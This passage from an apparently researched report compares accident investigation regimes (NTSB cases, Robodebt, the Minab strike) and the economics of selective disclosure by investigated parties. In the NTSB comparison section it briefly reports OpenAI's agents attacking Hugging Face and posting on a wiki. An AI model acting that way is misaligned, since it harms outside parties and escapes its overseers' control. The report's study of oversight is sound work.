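The outcome of the case supports the rule, however. In February 2020 the board released its evidence on the crash, about 500 pages according to the trade publication ISHN. The board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. Tesla's 2018 account was partly right, but it left out Autopilot's part in the crash. Tesla lost its place in the fact-finding when it was removed as a party, but it was still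 subject to subpoenas and the board could still publish. Tesla remained a party to two other NTSB investigations.

### Damages suits and the aviation treaty

US law prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Litigants can still use the underlying facts. A family suing over a crash like the one in Tempe could use detection times from the docket, but could not show a jury the board's conclusion that the company's safety culture was inadequate.

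This gives companies a reason to cooperate and lets the board be blunt without deciding who pays. Much of the burden falls on victims, who have to prove again what the board has already concluded. Neither they nor their lawyers can become parties to the investigation, while the company's engineers help examine the evidence. The board makes representatives certify that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but they still keep the knowledge they gain.

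International aviation has similar rules under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Its investigators must be independent, and their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries closely connected to the aircraft, such as those where it was designed, built or registered, can send representatives, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer.

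Under Annex 13, the investigating country also sends its draft report to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then either amend the report to include the substance of their comments or, if those countries wish, append the comments. Manufacturers and airlines can comment through their governments. The investigators should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If they don't, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

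ICAO cannot force a country to follow these rules. Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in December 2022. The NTSB objected that the report left out the NTSB's comments and published them itself, so readers could compare the two views. Readers cannot do this with OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report.

### Crash data with the descriptions removed

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects information on far more crashes than the NTSB investigates. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and it publishes the reports in a database. The company writes the description of each crash and can claim that the description is confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

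Until at least the end of 2025, Tesla claimed confidentiality for nearly all of its crash descriptions, including those for its robotaxis. Readers could see where and when a Tesla had crashed and what it had hit, but usually not what the car had done beforehand. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, let NHTSA publish its descriptions. Tesla argued in court that details of its systems' performance would help competitors. That is plausible for software versions, but saying that a car turned left into a cyclist's path would reveal little about how the software works, and other companies published such descriptions.

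A published description may also be incomplete, as Cruise's first reports to NHTSA were. Most entries in NHTSA's database are not checked against other evidence. The NTSB can check a company's account this way, and it can publish confidential details if a key finding depends on them.

### The Waymo investigations of 2026

The NTSB opened two investigations into Waymo in 2026. One concerns cars in Austin, Texas, that passed school buses while children were getting on or off. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that bus cameras had recorded 23 cases by late January, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. According to School Bus Fleet, the local school district is a party to the investigation alongside Waymo. So the board has video that Waymo did not supply and a second party with no reason to defend the company.

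The NTSB published preliminary facts on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car had stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A software update to recognise buses might not have prevented this, because the car had already stopped before the assistant gave the wrong answer. The board also noted that five other vehicles passed the same bus, a detail that may favour Waymo. It later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, Talk 1370 reported.

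The other investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, causing minor injuries. Five days later, Waymo wrote that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the starting speed and the braking. Parties to an investigation are not allowed to publish analysis like the comparison with a human driver while the investigation is under way. The NTSB later listed Waymo as a party, but it is unclear whether Waymo was already one when it published the comparison.

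Neither final report was likely to come quickly. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the Austin investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24 months. Waymo's cars have kept operating in the meantime.

NHTSA can act sooner because it does not have to wait for the NTSB to determine a cause. On 6 November it opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall, which covered the November 2025 software update, was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update. The total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came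 After the* (2026) notes, so readers cannot tell whether "most" means a dozen incidents or hundreds. To interpret the count, they would also need to know how far Waymo's cars had driven before and after the update.

### Recommendations and political pressure

Companies can refuse the NTSB's recommendations, though they usually follow them, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Uber cooperated with the Tempe investigation and later expanded its public safety report (*Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, Transport Topics). In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to improve safeguards in their driver-assistance systems, and by February 2020 only Tesla had not formally replied.

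Government agencies can also refuse the NTSB's recommendations. After the Tempe crash, the board asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing self-driving cars on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days, within the 90 days the law gives the transport department to answer such a recommendation. The assessments were still voluntary in 2025.

The president appoints the NTSB's five board members, subject to Senate approval, and by law can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued. Unlike METR, a public investigator doesn't need a company's goodwill, but the government can put pressure on it. The board sometimes has to criticise agencies that answer to the president, as it criticised NHTSA in 2019, and members may find that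 harder if they can lose their jobs. Brown's dismissal does not prove interference in any investigation.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Heidy Khlaaf argued in the New York Times story carried by The Indian Express that trade secrets need not keep investigators out, and the NTSB's rules support this. They even allow the board to publish a trade secret if a key finding depends on it. Although Uber was competing to develop self-driving cars in 2019, readers still learned its braking limits, how its software classified objects and why the software discarded their past positions. By contrast, OpenAI allowed only thirty excerpts from its agents' reasoning.

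The party system could also work for AI incidents. In the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records that the other lacked, much as Uber and Volvo did. Under NTSB-style rules, both would have sent engineers to establish the facts together. OpenAI could have proposed its own findings, but it could not have limited the investigators' questions or published its July posts without permission. The restriction on publishing would have had a drawback, because other companies needed to hear about the attack quickly, and the investigators would have had to warn them.

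Finding the cause would be harder. Uber's engineers had written rules into the software, such as the one-second pause, and investigators could match those rules to a timeline of a few seconds. No engineer wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so to explain why they did, investigators would have to examine how the model was trained and run it again under different conditions. They would need the same control over the model that the NTSB has over the testing of physical evidence, along with enough computing power and staff to do this without relying on the developer.

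Crashes are also harder to hide, because there are witnesses, police and damaged vehicles. An AI agent can break into a company's internal systems without anyone outside the company knowing. Even a board with strong powers can't investigate incidents it never hears about, so proposals for an AI investigation board depend on requiring companies to report them.

Evidence may also disappear. After an aviation accident, US rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage and all relevant records until the NTSB releases them. A similar duty could have required OpenAI to keep the model available for investigators to test, though it would not have saved the messages OpenAI erased on 6 July, before it knew its agents were attacking anyone.

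## Governments investigating their own systems: Robodebt and the Minab strike

When a government's own automated system fails, the government can often choose who investigates, as Uber could not after the Tempe crash. It can also classify the evidence or treat it as a Cabinet secret. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent unlawful debt demands to welfare recipients for about four years, although lawyers, an ombudsman and a consultancy had each examined the scheme or the plan for it. A royal commission with strong legal powers later exposed most of what had gone wrong. Nobody with comparable powers has published an investigation of the US missile strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

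### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia reduces welfare payments according to what a recipient earns each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings themselves. From 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS) used an automated system to look for people who had reported too little. The system took a person's annual wages from tax records, divided them by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported. For annual wages W and reported earnings r, it inferred that the person had failed to declare

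W/26 − r

in that fortnight, whenever the result was above zero. DHS then invited the person to prove the inference wrong, and demanded money back from anyone who couldn't.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The average over the whole year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system wrongly calculates $13,000 of undeclared earnings. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes, and many welfare recipients have irregular work.

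It was also unlawful. The Royal Commission found that averaging did not calculate income as the Social Security Act requires, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). DHS had planned 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. Its demands went back to 2010–11, so some people had to find proof of earnings from years earlier. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

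In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The budget proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

### What the Ombudsman was told

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. DHS paused the scheme that month to fix operational problems.

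DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They also left it out of their reply to the Ombudsman's first request for information. When the Ombudsman asked specifically for DSS's legal advice in February, DSS sent a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice it had obtained after the inquiry began. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had come under pressure. In a covering explanation, DSS falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that DHS had since changed its plans. DSS withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the first claim was false.

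The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) covers testimony that DHS, the department running the scheme, also withheld key documents about the scheme's possible illegality.

The Ombudsman's staff were not convinced by the advice they did receive, and in their draft report they questioned whether the scheme was legal. The final version, published in April 2017, left those questions out. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that he had still had doubts and should have referred DHS to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The Royal Commission thought he could also have commissioned outside legal advice. In its report, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, it questioned why he had not at least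 kept the draft's wording.

The departments therefore influenced the report's most important passage through what they told the Ombudsman, without needing a right to edit it. Glenn was independent of both departments, but he published less than his own staff suspected. He could have written that his office had been unable to settle whether averaging was lawful, but he left that out, and readers took the omission as approval. The New Daily notes that the report identified flaws but stopped short of calling averaging unlawful, whereas the NACC's summary of events says the Ombudsman determined that the scheme complied with the legislation. DHS restarted the scheme, which ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

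The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on departments to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the Ombudsman log all communications with a department during an inquiry of this kind. A later investigator could use the log to work out which changes to a draft had followed a department's comments.

### The consultants' report that DHS never received

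While the Ombudsman was investigating, DHS hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, phoned a PwC partner on 31 January 2017, and a deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, signed the contract two weeks later. The contract was for A$853,859 before tax and required a report at the end.

PwC planned to ask about the legal basis for the department's rules, but its scope left out the most important question, which was whether averaging produced accurate debts and what happened when DHS used it more widely. Even a complete and independent report might therefore have done little to explain why the scheme was unlawful.

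PwC's team worked in DHS's offices, near Golightly, who sent detailed comments on the slides PwC was preparing for the minister. At 10:30 p.m. on 17 April, she asked PwC to state clearly near the start that an online system was the right approach, "if it is PwC's view", because the media had questioned it. PwC agreed 13 minutes later. Golightly believed the team had already expressed this view in discussions, so she may not have been asking PwC to say something it didn't believe, but she was deciding which of its views the minister would read first. Eleven days later, a PwC partner wrote to a colleague that he wanted to discuss how far they were "selling the message of Malisa [Golightly] in particular versus presenting our analysis and views".

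PwC presented the slides to the minister on 22 May. By then someone at DHS had told PwC to call the final document an "implementation strategy", and one partner was referring to it as the "non-report". In a 106-page draft dated 30 May, PwC supported the scheme's overall intent but wrote that DHS needed to redesign its implementation and revise the expected savings. PwC never delivered the report. On 7 June it sent DHS its second invoice, for A$469,622.45 including tax, which DHS paid.

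The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell stopped the report because its details would damage the department's reputation and her own. The NACC examined the same events and found much less evidence against her. Neither DHS nor PwC had a written record of why PwC did not deliver the report. One PwC employee remembered a colleague saying that a partner had spoken to Campbell and that DHS did not need a report. The partner could not remember this conversation but accepted that it was possible. Campbell testified that she never knew PwC was writing anything besides the slides. Jason McNamara, the DHS manager who supervised the work, said that the slides were just as critical as the draft. He also thought it highly likely that DHS had avoided receiving the report because it feared a leak.

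It remains unclear who made the decision, but it had a similar effect to WilmerHale's oral findings at OpenAI, in that DHS held no final report that a journalist could request or an employee could leak. Unlike WilmerHale, PwC had written most of a report, and an investigator with the power to demand PwC's files could still find it. After the Royal Commission published its findings, PwC promised to repay the whole fee, according to Crikey (2023).

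### How the Royal Commission found the missing evidence

Australia's new government, elected in May 2022, set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that August under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge. A royal commission can compel people to testify and organisations to hand over documents. By its own count, this one issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents, and received more than 958,000 documents from the federal government. It questioned 115 witnesses in hearings that it streamed online.

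These powers let Holmes read the original instructions for the 2014 advice, the officials' emails and PwC's drafts, and compare them with what the Ombudsman and the Cabinet committee had received. The Ombudsman had mostly relied on the departments to choose the relevant documents. Holmes delivered her report of more than 990 pages on 7 July 2023, and the government published it the same day. The Commission corrected it four days later and listed the changes.

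The search seems to have been thorough. When the NACC demanded more documents from both departments in 2025, most of what it received duplicated material the Royal Commission had already collected. PwC sent eight documents, none of which recorded an instruction to drop the report.

Holmes could not obtain records that nobody had made, so she had to infer what had happened in some events. The NACC sometimes drew different inferences. For example, Holmes found that Campbell had told staff to stop work on a request for legal advice in January 2017, to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The NACC found no direct evidence of such an instruction, but it did find an email in which Campbell wrote that "we have to make sure" the scheme was lawful. It thought the most likely explanation was that Golightly had decided against outside advice after writing that she was unsure whether she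 wanted to "scare the horses". The two investigators disagreed even though both had legal powers and neither worked for a client. Anyone can compare their reasoning because both published the evidence behind it. Holmes also recommended standards for documenting important decisions, which would leave less to infer.

### The sealed chapter

Holmes left one chapter out of the published report. In it, she recommended that authorities investigate named individuals, and she asked the government to keep it sealed so that publication would not prejudice later trials or lawsuits. For more than two and a half years, the public knew she had referred people for investigation but could not read her findings about them.

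She had referred six people to the NACC, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. In April 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate any of them. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the agency found that its commissioner had mishandled a declared conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge then reconsidered the decision, and a different deputy commissioner started an investigation in April 2025 that included 35 days of private hearings.

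In March 2026, the NACC published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had misled the Ombudsman. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had been compelled to make during the investigation. Compelling people to give evidence can therefore make the public account more complete while making prosecution harder.

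After the investigations finished, the government said it would table the chapter in parliament, according to the Attorney-General's Department, and the chapter was public by April 2026. It had been sealed to protect trials, but none took place. Sealing it may still have been justified, because nobody could know that in 2023, and it spared four people from accusations of corruption that a later investigation rejected. The seal was also easier to defend than a permanent redaction, because Holmes had given a specific reason for secrecy and the government released the text once that reason no longer applied.

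### The strike on Minab and its unpublished investigation

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports list at least 123 children among the dead.

The US military used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, to help select and manage its targets. Maven uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

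In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the strike. The general leading it came from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike, but Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had ordered the investigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

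The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported. It can't easily blame the delay on an unfinished inquiry, because officials involved said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded publication in July. The next day, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

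The unnamed officials described a series of smaller failures. The military's main intelligence database still listed the school site as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving Centcom with one such specialist instead of ten, and no such specialist reviewed the site. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the error.

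This account warrants some caution because its sources chose what to disclose from a report that outsiders could not check, and they may have had reasons to blame Hegseth's cuts or a contractor's software. Some of it is easier to trust because anyone can check it against the satellite images.

### The disputed part played by AI

The extent of AI's contribution to the strike is disputed. According to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times, some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time to ask whether the naval base had changed.

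Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides could be right, if the software did everything the contract required but its users believed it did more. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. That suggests such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one or that it would have saved the school.

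Even less information is available about Anthropic's Claude. The military had integrated it into Maven, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, published that month. If Amodei is right, Anthropic depends on the Pentagon for the facts, much as the public does.

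To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to disclose what Maven displayed about the site, whether a language model had summarised or ranked it, and what the staff who approved it looked at. Without those details, other militaries could not tell from a finding of "over-reliance on AI" whether to change the software, the training or the time they allow for review. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

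The Pentagon's handling of another attack suggests what a released report might contain. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army investigated itself and in November briefed families of the dead. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the report is nearly 400 pages long, and more than 50 of those pages are entirely blank. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent deaths, but the same report includes sworn statements in which some soldiers said they had been worried about the port's security. Readers could therefore challenge the report's main conclusion despite the heavy redactions. The Army had not published the report, but CBS News (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*) and the Associated Press each obtained a copy.

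In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission, which did not need the Pentagon's permission to publish, found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike, in Lamerd. It wrote that the failure to verify the school as a military target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the mission's report as 18 pages long and not binding. The mission could judge the strike from its effects and from what was visible at the site, but it could not compel the US to hand over Maven's records.

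### Who can override government secrecy

| Ground for secrecy | What it could protect in these cases | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege | Advice to DSS and DHS on averaging | The government, as the client; a royal commission obtained the advice |
| Cabinet confidence | The 2015 budget proposal, and PwC's report if DHS had received it | The government; a royal commission obtained both documents |
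| Military secrecy | The Minab investigation | The president can declassify it; Congress can subpoena it |

Legal privilege works differently for a government than for Cruise or OpenAI because an election can change who controls the client. Ministers who inherit a scheme from their opponents have much less reason to protect the legal advice about it. Privilege was also not the reason the Ombudsman was misled. The Ombudsman eventually received the 2014 advice, but not the instructions behind it.

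Cabinet confidentiality lets ministers argue freely before they agree on a policy. That is a good reason to protect their discussions, but officials can also apply the confidentiality to documents that contain none. DHS intended to mark PwC's report "Sensitive: Cabinet", although it was a consultancy's review of an existing programme. Holmes recommended ending the exemption for Cabinet documents in Australia's freedom of information law and requiring a specific public-interest reason for keeping each one confidential. Her Commission counted 57 recommendations, whereas the Attorney-General's Department counts 56. The recommendation on Cabinet documents is the only one without a number.

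Military secrecy has the strongest justification of the three when it protects sources, weapons or people in an active war. That justification covers much less than the Pentagon has withheld about Minab. The walls around the school are visible in commercial images, and describing how a warning from 2019 failed to reach the right database would tell Iran little. The Pentagon could redact how Maven ranks targets and still publish who reviewed the site and what they missed.

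Congress could read the full report in a closed session, but a committee would have to vote for a subpoena, and the administration could fight it in court. Which party holds power therefore matters in both countries. Australia's Royal Commission began almost three years after the Solicitor-General's advice, and only after the government that had defended Robodebt lost an election. In the US, Republicans lost races in the midterm elections of 3 November, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more willing to demand the Minab report.

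## What control does to findings and to readers

Outsiders can usually tell who controlled a report, but they can seldom tell how much that control changed it, because they have no version by an unrestricted investigator to compare it with. Researchers in other fields have measured the effect by randomly changing the terms auditors work under, or by comparing what companies published with a complete official record. Very little of this research concerns AI, so readers have to judge case by case how well it applies.

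### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that, after a certain kind of AI incident, there is a 30% chance that the company's system has a serious fault. Investigators find such a fault 80% of the time and never report one that does not exist. Out of 1,000 incidents, 300 involve a fault, and investigators find 240 of these and miss 60. If companies publish every report, 760 will contain no adverse finding, made up of the 60 misses and the 700 cases with no fault. The chance of a fault behind such a report is 60/760, or about 8%, so reading one should substantially lower the reader's estimate from the initial 30%.

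Now suppose that companies silently remove three in four adverse findings. Another 180 reports then look clean, which makes 940, and 240 of those hide a fault. The chance is 240/940, or about 26%. If companies remove every adverse finding, all 1,000 reports look clean and the chance is back at 30%, as if nobody had investigated. When companies remove a share s of adverse findings, the chance of a fault behind a clean report is

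0.3(0.2 + 0.8s) / [0.7 + 0.3(0.2 + 0.8s)].

Next, suppose investigators must state when a company has removed something important, as in a redaction summary statement. All 180 reports with a hidden finding now carry a statement. If companies' harmless secrets also lead to a statement in 20% of the other 760 cases, that adds 152 reports, 12 of which concern a fault that the investigators missed.

| Report without an adverse finding | Number | With a serious fault | Chance of a fault |
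|---|---|---|---|
| Companies remove nothing | 760 | 60 | 8% |
| Companies silently remove three in four findings | 940 | 240 | 26% |
| Companies silently remove all findings | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Three in four removed, statement required: no statement | 608 | 48 | 8% |
| Three in four removed, statement required: statement present | 332 | 192 | 58% |

Readers can't learn from the statement what the company removed, but they can use it to tell apart two groups of reports that previously looked identical. A company with nothing to hide benefits because the figure for its clean report falls from 26% back to 8%.

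The statement is useful only if it is fairly rare. If harmless secrets led to one in 80% of the other cases, seeing a statement in a report would leave the reader's estimate at only 29%, about where it started. This is one argument for the high bar that METR set in its Frontier Risk Report.

The example also assumes that readers know how often companies remove findings, which in practice they don't. A reader who trusts companies to publish everything will infer 8% from a clean report when the right figure is 26%.

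### When silence gives bad news away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a version of the argument that companies should end up publishing bad news without being forced to. Suppose every company knows its own safety score, a whole number from 1 to 5, and can publish the score or stay silent, but cannot lie. If readers assume a silent company is average, they guess 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The companies that are still silent now average 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, so companies with a 2 publish. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, and readers know that a silent company scored 1.

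The argument holds only if publication is free, companies cannot lie, and readers think the matter through and know that the company has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when readers do not know this, a company with a bad score can hide among companies that have no score, as long as those companies cannot prove that they have none.

The size of the hiding place is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a share q of companies have one. A company publishes if its score beats what readers assume about silent companies, so the cutoff x must equal the average score of everyone who is silent, counting a company without a score as ½:

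x = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx].

The solution is x = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)), where q is the share of companies that have a score and x is the score below which they stay silent. If half of the companies have a score, those scoring below 0.41 stay silent. If 90% have one, those scoring below 0.24 still stay silent.

AI incidents usually fit Dye's version better. Until outsiders published the posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki, the public did not know about the episode and could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence. The public can likewise infer nothing from a participant's silent exit from METR's pilot. Marlet, the invented hospital software company, is in a weaker position because it announced an investigation, so its customers can draw their own conclusions if no report appears.

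However, readers do not always treat silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player held private information and another had to act with or without it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the other players to react, and these expectations were correct on average. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

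The point about feedback is the most worrying one for incident reports, because readers of a company's report may never find out what it left out, or may find out much later, as with Cruise's admission ten months after its law firm's report. Players in a laboratory can learn over many rounds what silence tends to mean. Regulators and specialist journalists get more practice than most readers, so they are probably harder to fool than the players were. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

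### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The investigated party can withhold findings from a report, but an investigator who depends on that party may never write them down in the first place. The best evidence of this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, and some auditors would reportedly sell a report for 10,000 rupees.

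*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors getting 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter getting 35,000. Engineers also repeated readings at some of the other factories so the researchers could see what auditors did under the old terms.

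The auditors reported about 85% of readings at those factories as within the legal limits, but only about 56% of the engineers' readings were, so 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' figures fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A figure just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously good. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making numbers up.

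The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them, so the reform did not just attract more honest firms. Some cheating continued, though. Auditors in the reformed group still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

Pollution also fell at the reformed factories, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

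Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. Random assignment and central payment may have much less effect unless somebody checks the results.

The trial supports the top grade that Ghanem and Al-Bander give to auditors whom the audited company neither appoints nor pays. How far it applies to AI investigations depends on what the investigators are asked to find. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again a week or two later. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent would be a second team rereading a random sample of transcripts. That would work for checking how many agents joined an attack, but much less well for judging whether Cruise's staff meant to mislead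 a regulator.

The auditors, who sold reports for less than it costs to take the measurements, also had little in common with Quinn Emanuel. The trial did not test what happens when an investigator such as METR takes no fee but depends on a company for access and goodwill. The factories had reason to care about an honest report because Gujarat's regulator could have their electricity cut off, whereas an AI company that faces no penalty for a bad report might accept it.

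### What happens between the result and publication

Drug trials offer a rare chance to compare what companies published with what they knew. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the manufacturer must register the trials it intends to rely on, say in advance how it will analyse them, and submit all the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

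| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

According to the FDA, 51% of the trials had positive results, but the journals reported positive results for 94% of the trials they published (48 of 51). The journals also overstated the drugs' average effect by about a third, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's full record.

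Based on the table, the omission of 23 trials accounts for roughly half of the gap between 51% and 94%. If the journals had reported the other 51 trials as the FDA judged them, 37 would have been positive, or 73%. The other half of the gap comes from eleven trials that were published with a better result than the FDA had found. All eleven had failed on the measure the company had named in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

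Banning publication vetoes would therefore solve only part of the problem for incident reports. A veto can keep findings unpublished, as with the missing trials. The eleven rewritten trials are closer to Marlet's press release, or to Anthropic's public wording in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. The FDA could spot the rewriting because it had each trial's main question on file beforehand. An investigation could do something similar by publishing its questions at the start, so that readers could later see which ones the report answered. Readers of the Hugging Face report first saw its seven questions together with the answers.

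Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit disappointing trials, journals had rejected them, or both. Their comparison therefore measures selective publication in general, not just company control. Selective reporting also extends beyond antidepressants, since the review *Reporting bias in medical research* found it for around 50 treatments in 40 medical conditions.

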